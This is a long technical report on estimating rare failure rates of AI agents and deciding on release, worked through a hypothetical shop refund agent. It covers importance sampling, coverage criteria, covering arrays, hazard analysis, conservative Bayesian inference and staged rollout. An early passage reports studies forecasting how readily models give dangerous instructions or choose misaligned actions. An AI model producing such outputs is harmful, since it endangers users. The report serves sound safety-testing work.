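The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but many of the probabilities were so small that missing them by several factors of ten makes little practical difference. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline, which is an important advantage in a safety test.

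In most of these experiments, a "failure" was one specific sentence or keyword, because the researchers could read its probability directly from the model, although there are many other ways to give the same dangerous instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. The average error in the highest elicitation probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the test left out substances for which the model readily gave the keyword.

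They also tried the method on misaligned actions, by giving a model many different standing instructions and asking it two-option multiple-choice questions. The method's estimates of the share of instructions that led to a bad choice were off by an average of 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. Choosing an option in a quiz is still very different from taking the action during a task.

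A line through ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and the researchers did not examine what happens when they don't. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the regular pattern may reflect the mix of prompts in the dataset more than the model itself. If so, a forecast from one set of prompts could be accurate for similar prompts but useless for the shop's customers.

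Angell and colleagues built on this idea, using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, not just a specific sentence. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a request whose risk exceeded a given level, and the predictions were accurate. However, this was a much easier forecasting test than Anthropic's, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, while Anthropic's forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the test used. Because the split was random, nearly all the requests in the second group would also have had close variants in the first.

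### What a team needs, and what is untested for agents

| Method | Source of rarity | What the team needs | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Unusual outputs | Model weights and fixed prompts | Single answers, up to 50 tokens for the rarest events |
| ALE | Unusual outputs | Token probabilities before and after safety training, and fixed prompts | Short pieces of code |
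| Subset simulation (RARETRAP) | Unusual inputs | A severity score and a prompt generator, but no weights | Single responses to random strings |
| Multilevel splitting | Unusual inputs | Internal activations and a distribution of inputs | One output token from very small models |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Unusual inputs, ranked by how readily they elicit a failure | A representative set of prompts and an elicitation probability for each | Single answers and multiple-choice questions |

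None of these studies tested its method on an agent that uses tools over several steps. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with a user simulator, and Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their line to a whole multi-turn test procedure, but neither group tried it. Yang and colleagues cite agents as their motivation, but their experiments stop at 50 tokens.

If the shop rents its model from an AI company, it can't alter the weights, so it would have to leave importance sampling to the company. It could use subset simulation for failures that can be measured by degree, such as runaway length or the number of repeated calls. It could also try extreme-value forecasting by running each request many times, but running 1,000 requests 100 times each would take 100,000 sessions. Anthropic's researchers suggest reducing the number of runs by stopping early on requests that are unlikely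 to be among the riskiest.

### Precise estimates that miss most of the failures

Suppose the refund agent can pay twice after a timeout in two ways. In 2 sessions in 100,000 it repeats the payment call. In another 8 in 100,000 it tells the customer that the payment failed, the customer asks again, and it pays again. The true rate of double payment is therefore 10 in 100,000. The team's altered agent repeats the call in 40% of sessions, but pays again after reporting a failed payment in only 1 in 10,000.

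In 500 runs, the altered agent repeats the call about 200 times. Those failures all have similar weights, so the team estimates a failure rate of 2 in 100,000, with a margin of error of about 11%. There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 runs contains the failure involving the customer, in which case the estimate is five times too low despite its small margin of error.

In the other 5% of cases, that failure appears, with a weight of 0.8. A single occurrence raises the estimate to about 162 in 100,000, which is 16 times too high. The overestimates and underestimates balance over many repetitions, so the method is unbiased. But a team that runs it once will nearly always get an underestimate, and nothing in its 500 runs will reveal the missing failure.

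Reichherzer and colleagues found a real case of this. One version of Qwen3-8B failed a secure-coding task 21 times in direct sampling, a rate of about 1 in 8,300. Importance sampling from ALE's batch put the rate at about 1 in 640,000, which is 1.3% of the directly sampled rate. The 95% interval was narrow but far too low, running from 0.8% to 2% of the directly sampled rate. The altered model had failed in other ways, and its failures included none of the failing programs from the direct sample.

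ALE's extrapolation was only 31% too high on the same task, because it follows the trend in the overall failure rate and doesn't need the altered model to produce the same failures. But on another task where the altered model rarely produced the right kinds of failure, the extrapolated rate was about an eighth of the true one.

The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, can't detect a missing region either. Yang and colleagues point out that it depends only on the weights of the runs in the batch, so it can stay high even when the batch misses whole groups of failures. In the refund example, the 200 repeated calls would give an excellent effective sample size.

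Subset simulation can miss a type of failure if its first level discards the requests that can trigger it. Suppose some requests normally get a very short answer but send the agent into an endless loop when a tool times out. The team will probably discard them at the first level, along with the other requests that get short answers, and every later level will then explore variations on the wrong requests. An extreme-value forecast goes wrong in a similar way if the test set lacks the riskiest kind of request, because the ten highest scores will all come from less risky kinds.

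A team can catch some of these errors by estimating the rate with two methods that rest on different assumptions, as ALE does with extrapolation and importance sampling, and investigating any large gap between the results. If the team has a few real examples of the failure, it can also calculate how likely the altered model would have been to produce each one. A real failure that the altered model would almost never produce is a clear warning that the estimate is too low. The shop could run this check for double payments if it had used its bank statement to find even one trace of a customer who asked again.

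## Measuring what a test suite has exercised

A team can also examine its tests without estimating any rates. The shop's engineers may not know how often the payment tool times out after paying, or how many customers pay in two currencies, but they can list the conditions they think could matter and check how many the tests have exercised. A coverage criterion is a rule for making such a list and measuring the fraction exercised.

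The coverage fraction doesn't depend on how common anything is, so a team can calculate it before the agent has any users. For the same reason, it can't be used to estimate the failure rate. It counts every gap equally instead of weighting each one by its share of use, as blind mass does, so a suite that exercises 90% of a list might miss a tenth of real sessions, half of them, or hardly any.

Programmers have long used such criteria for conventional software. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at its decision points that they produce. Neither measures much of an agent's behavior. The refund agent's code might be little more than a loop that sends the conversation to the model, runs whichever tool the model selects and adds the result to the conversation. One ordinary refund would execute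 most of it, but the choice to send all $60 to the card happens inside the model and corresponds to no line of code.

Researchers have tried to measure neuron coverage, which is how many of a model's artificial neurons the tests activate. *RACC* (2026) explains that neuron coverage criteria were designed for small networks and become impractical for large language models. *M³-Test* (2026) cites evidence that raising neuron coverage doesn't reliably help testers find defects.

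Huo and colleagues report that no widely accepted standard exists for how thoroughly to test an agent. Teams rely on their own judgement, for example by sampling traces, grouping similar queries or setting an acceptable failure threshold, so testing is hard to compare across projects.

### Tools, paths, states, boundaries and models

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five measures for agents, each between 0 and 1.

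| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tools | Tools the agent called at least once, divided by tools available |
| Paths | Distinct sequences of actions and tool calls observed, divided by the estimated number possible |
| States | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states observed and λ is the number the team expects |
| Boundaries | Extreme values of tool parameters that the tests tried, divided by all such extremes |
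| Models | Language models tested, divided by models the agent is meant to support |

Tool coverage is the easiest to satisfy. The agent called all four of the shop's tools during the first kettle refund, so this single session gives 100% tool coverage even though the agent sent the money to the wrong place. Boundary coverage is harder to satisfy because it requires refunds of the smallest and largest amounts the payment tool accepts.

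Nobody knows how many paths are possible, so Bhardwaj estimates the total with Chao's formula for unseen species. For the earlier log of 5,000 traces, the formula gave about 163 unseen patterns. If each pattern is a path and the log contains 400 distinct ones, path coverage is 400/563, or 71.0%. If the next trace follows a new path, the estimated total rises faster than the number found, and coverage falls to 70.8%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can happen in small suites. The coverage figure also tends to be too high, because 163 is a lower bound on the number of unseen patterns.

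The measure for states is hard to interpret. A team that expects 100 states and finds all 100 scores 63%. If it had expected only 50, the same tests would score 86%.

Bhardwaj multiplies the five measures together and takes the fifth root, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. Smaller gaps are easier to miss in the total. For example, a suite that covers all tools and models, 71% of paths, 63% of states and 25% of boundaries scores 65% overall, although three-quarters of the extreme values are untested.

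### Written instructions as a checklist

The shop could instead start from what it has told the agent to do. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) applies this idea to skills, documents of reusable instructions for agents. It rewrites each testable instruction in the form "When (condition), the agent shall (behaviour)". For example, one of the shop's instructions would become "When a customer paid by two methods, the agent shall refund each part of the payment to the method it came from".

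A test covers an instruction if the instruction's condition arises during the test, whether or not the agent obeys. The kettle refund covers the rule about split payments, even though the agent breaks that rule. A refund for an order paid entirely by card doesn't cover it, because the payment isn't split.

Tan and colleagues tried this on SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks with 202 skill documents. A language model proposed constraints and people corrected them, producing a total of 4,283. In one pass through the benchmark, five combinations of agent and model covered between 38.66% and 45.51% of the constraints on average. Combining repeated passes would give a higher figure. The model that judged coverage agreed with people 89% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 98% of the time.

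Agents that completed more tasks didn't cover more constraints. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 53% of the tasks and OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash only 33%, but each covered about 44% of the constraints. For each agent, successful runs covered more constraints than unsuccessful ones, by 10 percentage points on average, but still left roughly 40% to 50% untested.

The method also distinguishes an instruction that the agent disobeyed from one that never applied. When Tan and colleagues rewrote skills to emphasise instructions that agents had disobeyed in failed tasks, an average of 16% of those tasks then succeeded, though some would probably have succeeded on a second try anyway.

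This kind of checklist can only be as complete as the instructions. If the shop's policy never mentions payment timeouts, the team can reach 100% without testing one.

### The software around the model

Code coverage is still useful for the part of an agent that is ordinary software, often called the harness. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten widely used open-source agents. They focused on code whose behaviour depends on the model's output, such as a check that blocks any refund request above $100. The tests executed 44% of the lines in this code on average, ranging from 5% to 93%.

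The researchers then sampled 700 branch conditions from it. Tests fully cover a condition if they produce every possible outcome, which for the $100 check means one request below the limit and one above. The tests fully covered 26% of the sampled conditions, partly covered 25% and missed the rest.

Coverage was highest for conditions that handle tool calls, with 63 of 165 fully covered. It was lowest for those that control orchestration, meaning how the agent's steps and components work together. The tests fully covered 14 of these 98 conditions and didn't exercise 62 at all. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow fixed formats. Orchestration often depends on everything that has happened so far in a run, so a tester has to reconstruct that history.

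Developers usually write such tests with prepared replies in place of a real model, so a test can show that the harness blocks a $500 refund but not whether the model would ever request one.

### Testing combinations of conditions

Some failures occur only when several conditions combine. Suppose the shop's engineers list eight conditions, such as the payment method, the currency and the payment tool's response, and give each four possible values. That makes 65,536 combinations (4^8), too many to run. But eight conditions form only 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 possible pairs of values, for a total of 448. Every test includes 28 of these pairs of values, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 448.

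A smaller example shows how this works. Three conditions with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests include every pair of values:

| Test | Payment | Payment tool | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card | Replies | One |
| 2 | Card | Times out | Two |
| 3 | Split | Replies | Two |
| 4 | Split | Times out | One |

Testers call such a table a covering array. This one would reveal a failure that requires both a split payment and a timeout, provided the agent fails every time they coincide. It would miss a failure that also requires two currencies. To catch that, the team has to cover combinations of three conditions.

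For the list of eight conditions, the numbers grow like this:

| Values tested together | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests that could cover them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 448 | 16 |
| 3 | 3,584 | 64 |
| 4 | 17,920 | 256 |
| 6 | 114,688 | 4,096 |

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) say in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that the number of tests needed in practice may be two or three times the minimum. Choosing tests at random is less efficient. On average, 48 random tests would miss about 20 of the shop's 448 pairs.

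The evidence for testing only small combinations comes from records of past failures. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends testing combinations of four to six values for strong assurance, but warns that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

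The rule probably carries over to an agent's harness and tools, which are conventional software. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, explain the pattern partly by how branch conditions are distributed in code. A language model's decisions don't come from such branch conditions, because the model can respond to any part of a long conversation. So there is much less reason to expect the rule to hold for mistakes such as misreading a customer's request.

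Kuhn and colleagues limit the argument to software whose inputs have few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Agents often meet neither condition. The nearest case in their evidence is NASA's Remote Agent, a program that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. Testing all pairs found over 80% of two kinds of planning bug but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Failures that need many conditions are also hard to find and reproduce, so they may be missing from the records behind the rule.

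The guarantee also depends on how a team divides up its conditions, as *M³-Test* points out for tests that alter images and text together. If the shop treated payment method and currency as one condition with 16 values, covering all pairs would mean testing each combination of method and currency with every value of the other conditions, which would take at least 64 tests instead of 16.

### Working back from harm

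A team can also build its list from the outcomes it most wants to prevent. Engineers use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to do this for aircraft and cars. They define the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of what controls what, and ask how each control action could cause harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to systems built on machine learning, with a checklist of six ways an action can go wrong. For the refund agent's payment call, they might be:

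| The payment is | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent promises a refund but never sends it |
| Incorrect | All $60 goes to the card |
| Mistimed | The agent pays after the refund period has ended |
| Out of sequence | The agent pays before checking who the customer is |
| Prolonged | The agent keeps paying after the refund is complete |
| Stopped early | The customer gets the $40 but not the $20 voucher credit |

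For each of these, the engineers look for loss scenarios, which are the states or events that could lead to it. A repeated payment, for example, could result from a timeout after the first payment has gone through, or from a customer asking again in a new session. Hazard coverage is the share of these scenarios that the team has tested. This approach directs effort towards serious failures, including those nobody has seen, whereas a covering array gives equal weight to a double payment and a clumsy greeting.

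Language models can help draft the lists. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), people reviewed a model's suggestions for a car's brake-hold system and judged 39 of 50 unsafe actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. These figures don't measure how many hazards the model missed.

### Situations on the road

Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because they can't wait for every dangerous situation to occur on a real road. One measure they use is situation coverage, the share of possible situations, inside and outside the vehicle, that the tests have included. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications and found that six used situation coverage, while 12 used requirements coverage, which is based on written requirements.

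To count situations, testers have to divide continuous quantities into ranges. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) used three distances, including how close the car's target was to an obstacle. The researchers chose them mostly because they were easy to understand and implement, and admitted that they were not ideal. The refund shop would also have to divide the age of an order into ranges, and could sensibly do so at 30 days, where its policy changes.

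Covering more situations doesn't necessarily make a test suite better. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated pedestrians ranging from random walkers to ones that planned their movements around the car. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while it could still avoid a collision. When there were few pedestrians, the more purposeful ones produced more interesting tests but covered fewer situations, because each test ended as soon as it became interesting. A team that chose its tests by situation coverage alone would have preferred the random walkers.

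### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

All these criteria rest on the assumption that a suite with higher coverage will find more failures. Evidence from conventional software is mixed, partly because larger suites tend to have higher coverage and would find more failures anyway. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes in which code coverage was not strongly correlated with a suite's effectiveness once they controlled for its size.

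Fault seeding is a more direct check. Testers put deliberate faults into a program and count how many the suite catches. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites evidence that suites which catch seeded faults also tend to catch real ones. Xiong and colleagues studied ten agents and found that the developers' tests caught an average of 34% of the faults seeded in code that depends on the model's output. The tests never ran the code containing another 38%, and they ran the code containing a further 26% without detecting the faults.

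The published figures for the ten agents give a correlation of about 0.97 between the share of this code's lines that the tests executed and the share of seeded faults they caught. This correlation isn't conclusive, because a test can't catch a fault in code it never executes, and developers who test more of their code may also write better checks. Coverage also leaves a lot unexplained. Aider's tests executed 54% of these lines and caught 35% of the faults, while OpenClaw's executed 57% and caught 53%.

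Xiong and colleagues also built a system that generates tests for harnesses. They tried it on 250 past bugs and told it which functions or classes contained each one. Its tests found 43 of the bugs, while the best general-purpose test generator found 2, so even tests aimed at the right code usually missed the bug. When the researchers removed the system's support for setting up realistic data and interactions between components, it found only 15. In current versions of the agents, the system found 88 unreported bugs, including one that left passwords and similar secrets in Browser Use's saved history.

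These results concern the harness, and evidence about the model's own choices is much weaker. Bhardwaj states that higher agent coverage finds more faults and cites experiments as confirmation, but those experiments measured things like response length and running time, not faults found. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still in preparation. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon and Chenouard, 2026) measures how well tests cover the requirements in a prompt. Using this measure to guide test generation uncovered over 30% more faults than using code coverage, but the tests were for code that a language model had written, not for an agent at work.

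A team could settle the question for its own agent by seeding faults and comparing suites of the same size. Bhardwaj suggests changes such as deleting an instruction, removing a tool or cutting off part of the context. The comparison takes many runs because the agent's results vary even without a seeded fault. Bhardwaj's formula for comparing two versions requires about 215 runs of each for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%. Testing 30 seeded faults this way on a single task would take more than 6,000 runs.

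### Passing once

Coverage is also weaker evidence when an agent's behavior varies randomly. In conventional software, a test that passes will usually pass again. In the simulated timeouts, the refund agent paid twice about 30% of the time, so a single timeout test has about a 70% chance of passing, and the situation would then count as covered.

Suppose a failure occurs only when a timeout and a split payment happen together, and then only 30% of the time. A covering array of 32 tests includes each pair of values twice on average, so the team has about a 49% chance of missing the failure even though the tests cover every pair. Running the whole array 15 times would take 480 runs and test each pair about 30 times. If none of those 30 tests failed, the rule of three would put the upper bound on that pair's failure rate at 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 4,800 runs.

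A less misleading criterion would count a situation as covered only after a chosen number of runs. The team could require more runs for double payments than for mistakes that cost nobody money.

### What the list leaves out

Coverage measures only the conditions that a team has listed. Suppose the shop has covered all 448 pairs and then realises that a customer can return to the same request in a new session. Adding a ninth condition for this, with four values, raises the total to 576 pairs. If all the earlier tests used a single session, they cover 480 of these. Coverage has dropped from 100% to 83%, although the tests are the same and the team understands its agent better. A team that has to report a high figure therefore has a reason to keep its list short.

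It is especially hard to list everything an agent might do. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that testers don't need to list every behaviour in advance, but they do need to bound the possibilities well enough for a sample to represent the whole. Agents make the possibilities harder to bound because they choose their own sources of information, act on their surroundings and carry memories from one session to the next.

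One response is to restrict what the agent may do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that a bank state how independently an agent may act, where it may operate, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. Each statement leads to tests that the agent can fail, including tests of how it handles requests outside its permitted area. Testers can't list every strange request, but they can check whether the agent stops and asks for help when it gets one.

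A test suite can miss even a failure with a single cause if the value that triggers it is not on the list of values to test. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's and a number conversion in the software failed. A covering array built from Ariane 4's horizontal velocities could have reached 100% coverage without including one high enough to cause the failure.

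## Combining thin evidence into a release decision

When the shop decides whether to release its new refund agent, it has many test results for ordinary refunds, fewer for unusual ones and very few for rare exceptions. It also has an estimate of how much use falls outside these three groups. It can combine the test results and the estimate into a single upper bound on the agent's failure rate in real use.

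### Adding up the situations

Every session belongs either to a group of situations the team has tested or to the unseen remainder. The overall failure rate is the sum of each group's failure rate multiplied by its share of use. The team doesn't know those failure rates, but its tests give an upper bound for each tested group, and the unseen group can't fail more than 100% of the time. So, with three tested groups:

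overall failure rate ≤ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃ + w(unseen) × 1

Here w is a group's share of use and U is the upper bound on its failure rate. To be 95% confident that the bounds for all three tested groups hold at once, the team divides the 5% risk of error by three and allows each group 1.67%. After n tests without a failure, a group's upper bound is −ln(0.0167)/n, or about 4.1/n, instead of the usual 3/n.

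| Situations | Share of use | Tests, all without failure | Upper bound | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 3,000 | 0.14% | 0.12 points |
| Unusual | 7% | 600 | 0.68% | 0.05 points |
| Exceptions | 2% | 100 | 4.1% | 0.08 points |
| Unseen | 1% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 point |
| All | 100% | 3,700 | | 1.25% |

At 50,000 sessions a day, a 1.25% failure rate would mean about 630 failures, 500 of them in unseen situations. The true number may be far lower, but the team has no evidence about those 500 sessions.

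Running ten times as many routine tests would lower the total bound only from 1.25% to 1.14%. Another 100 tests of exceptions would lower it by 0.04 percentage points, about ten times as much as another 100 routine tests. For a fixed number of tests, the bound is lowest when the number in each group is proportional to the square root of that group's share of use. Here that means about 2,590 routine tests, 720 unusual ones and 390 exceptions, which gives a bound of 1.20%. However the team divides its tests among known situations, the bound can't fall below 1%.

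Strigini (2025) makes a similar calculation for new airliners. If 90% of newly certified models had at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% had one in 100, a passenger on a new model would face a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the less safe 10%.

A low overall failure rate can also hide frequent failures on one type of task. If the agent failed on every exception, its overall failure rate would rise by only 2 percentage points. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which evaluates how agent systems route their work, therefore recommends breaking results down by task type and difficulty. Under the scheme in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, an agent that misses a minimum safety requirement can't be approved, however good its average performance. The shop could set such a requirement for double payments.

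### Keeping the agent out of unfamiliar situations

If a person handled every unfamiliar session, the bound on the agent's own failures would fall from 1.25% to 0.25%. The shop's staff would take on 500 more sessions a day, which would add $2,900 to daily costs if a session costs 20 cents with the agent and $6 with a person. Handing over the exceptions as well would cost another $5,800 a day and lower the bound only to 0.17%. In Pal and Bhattacharya's general formula for this cost, each step a person takes over adds the difference between the human and automated costs.

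The benefit depends on the agent recognising unfamiliar sessions. If it hands over only 80% of them, the unseen group still contributes 0.2 points and the bound is 0.45%. The team can't test this directly on situations nobody has seen, but it could remove a known situation, such as orders in two currencies, from the agent's instructions and check whether the agent hands those orders over.

Enforcing the limit in conventional software is safer. If the payment tool rejects any order in two currencies, the agent can't pay one out even if it fails to notice the second currency. *Agent Reliability Profiles* puts agents that ask for help when uncertain in a different tier from agents that software blocks from acting out of bounds. For agents that ask for help, it identifies the handover itself as the source of risk.

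Many companies already restrict their agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 68% of the agents studied take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a Microsoft assistant that was about 90% accurate and at first supported only the most common "what if" questions, with wider coverage to follow.

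*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the bank Nubank that hand a customer over to a person when the request is outside their defined routines, they can't retrieve the data they need, or their confidence in the answer is low. It also warns that a team can raise an agent's satisfaction score just by handing over the hard cases. The shop should therefore track its handover rate alongside its failure rate, or it could mistake a more cautious agent for a more capable one.

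### When the shares of use are wrong

The shares of use are estimates too. The table keeps the same test results and changes only the shares.

| Routine | Unusual | Exceptions | Unseen | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.72% |
| 90% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 1.25% |
| 88% | 7% | 4% | 1% | 1.33% |
| 85% | 9% | 3% | 3% | 3.30% |

The bound hardly changes if the share of exceptions doubles, but it nearly triples if the unseen share triples. If the 1% unseen share came from a log of 5,000 traces in which 50 patterns occurred once and 20 occurred twice, sampling error alone would give a range of about 0.6% to 1.4%. New customers, or a candidate that makes different choices from the old agent, could push the share well outside that range. It is sensible to base the decision on the least favourable shares the team considers plausible.

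### Counting what the team knew before testing

These bounds leave out everything the team knew before testing. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes someone's initial beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few people can justify a complete prior, and when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's details.

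In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor specifies only part of a prior and assumes the worst case for the rest. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. The assessor states a target failure rate, ε, and their confidence, θ, that the system meets it. Suppose the shop's assessor is 90% confident that the refund agent fails in at most one session in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails in at most one in 1,000.

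Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The worst one for this claim has only two possible failure rates:

- The 90% goes on exactly one in 10,000. This is the highest rate that meets the target, so it is the one that clean runs support least.
- The other 10% goes just above one in 1,000. The claim is then false, but only barely, so clean runs take longest to rule this rate out.

With p as the claimed limit, here one in 1,000, Bayes' theorem gives the confidence after n clean runs:

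confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The confidence reaches 95% after about 830 clean runs, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. The number depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence:

| Confidence before testing that the agent meets the target | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The amount of testing a self-driving car needs also depends on how confident the assessor already is in its safety. To show with 95% confidence that the car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, it must drive 275 million miles without a fatality, by a conventional calculation. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million, while one who was only 10% confident would need 476 million.

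An assessor who starts at 95% needs no tests, so the argument is only as good as the reasons for the initial figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on how similar systems turned out after similar checks. The shop might have such a record for the conventional software that blocks refunds larger than the purchase, but it would struggle to defend 90% for the decisions of a new language model.

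A single failure raises the number of runs needed from 830 to about 7,700, assuming the system's failure rate is at least one in a million. The assessor also has to state a minimum rate like this to allow for a failure. Without it, the good case under the worst prior is a system that never fails, and a single failure rules that out.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior doesn't represent what the assessor actually believes. It also changes with the claim, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be for another. Nor does conservative inference always reduce the amount of testing. In one of their examples, an assessor who treats every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 successes to be 99% sure that the next 46 runs will succeed. An assessor who commits only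 to the probabilities of three ranges of failure rate needs between 39,000 and 47,000 in the worst case.

Vague records can also undermine it. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a log which counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. The shop would benefit from recording overpayments and underpayments separately.

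### After an update

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a common argument for releasing an update: earlier versions have run safely for over a year, and the new one does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks, so it must be safe too. An obvious objection is that the year of safe use was with a different system.

A model update can improve an agent overall and still break something that used to work. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent no longer looked up a customer's data before answering. GPT-4.1 had done this without an explicit instruction, but GPT-5 needed one. Once the team added it, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on every measure except conciseness.

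Zhao and colleagues reply that a team can give old evidence partial credit. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again finds the worst prior that fits. If the shop's old version had 830 clean runs, the same claim about the new version would require:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New clean runs needed |
|---|---|
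| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 240 |
| 90% | 1,450 |
| 80% | 2,190 |

An assessor who could directly justify the original 90% confidence for the new version would need only 830 runs and could ignore the old ones. When the assessor has real doubts about the update, the old runs add little evidence, because they can't show whether the update made things worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studied an easier case, in which the same car moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and more winter scenarios brought diminishing returns. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

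The reply is reasonable for a small change, such as a reworded refund email. It is much weaker for a new underlying model, because few teams could justify 99% confidence that the model is no worse in every situation that matters.

Fixing a bug is also an update. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after a fix, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. In the example with 4,602 successes, a team that saw one failure would then need 9,229 runs in total.

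### Releasing in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Developers can resolve the remaining uncertainty about a system only by deploying it, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy it. As a compromise, a team can release the system in stages, accepting a limited amount of harm in return for data.

The stages often begin with shadow mode, in which the new agent receives live requests but nobody acts on its output. This harms no customers, and the requests are more recent than those in a log. But customers are still talking to the old agent, so the team can't learn how they would respond to the new one. MetaRoute-Bench recommends replaying old traces first, then running in shadow mode, then letting the system carry out low-risk tasks, and finally comparing it with the existing system in a randomised trial. *Risk-based test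 framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that a team should decide in advance what would make it stop.

When real customers start to use the agent, the size of each stage determines what the team can learn. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new version 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. For the shop, that and two other possible stages would mean:

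| Stage | Sessions | Failure rate ruled out if none fail | Expected failures if 1 session in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic for one day | 500 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| 5% for one day | 2,500 | 0.12% | 2.5 |
| 10% for two days | 10,000 | 0.03% | 10 |
| All traffic for one day | 50,000 | 0.006% | 50 |

By the rule of three, if an agent fails at a given rate, a stage large enough to rule out that rate would see about three failures on average. Three double payments on a $60 kettle would cost the shop $180, some of which it could recover, but three leaks of customers' bank details would be unacceptable.

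Small stages also limit damage only when harm grows with the number of sessions. If a single session could expose the whole customer database, giving the agent 1% of traffic would make a leak less likely on any day but no less severe. The shop needs conventional software that blocks failures like that before the first stage begins.

The team also has to notice failures while the stage is still running. Customers may not notice the voucher mistake for weeks, so unless somebody checks the traces, the team learns little about it from two days without complaints.

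Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how quickly the stages can grow. Their basic version suits systems that might have no dangerous faults, such as the check on refund size. If the shop is 90% confident that the check has no faults, then after any period without a failure it can be 95% confident of completing three times as many further sessions without one. After 500 clean sessions, it could go on to stages of 1,500, 6,000, 24,000 and 96,000. With only 50% initial confidence, the next stage could be a fifth of the sessions already completed, or 100.

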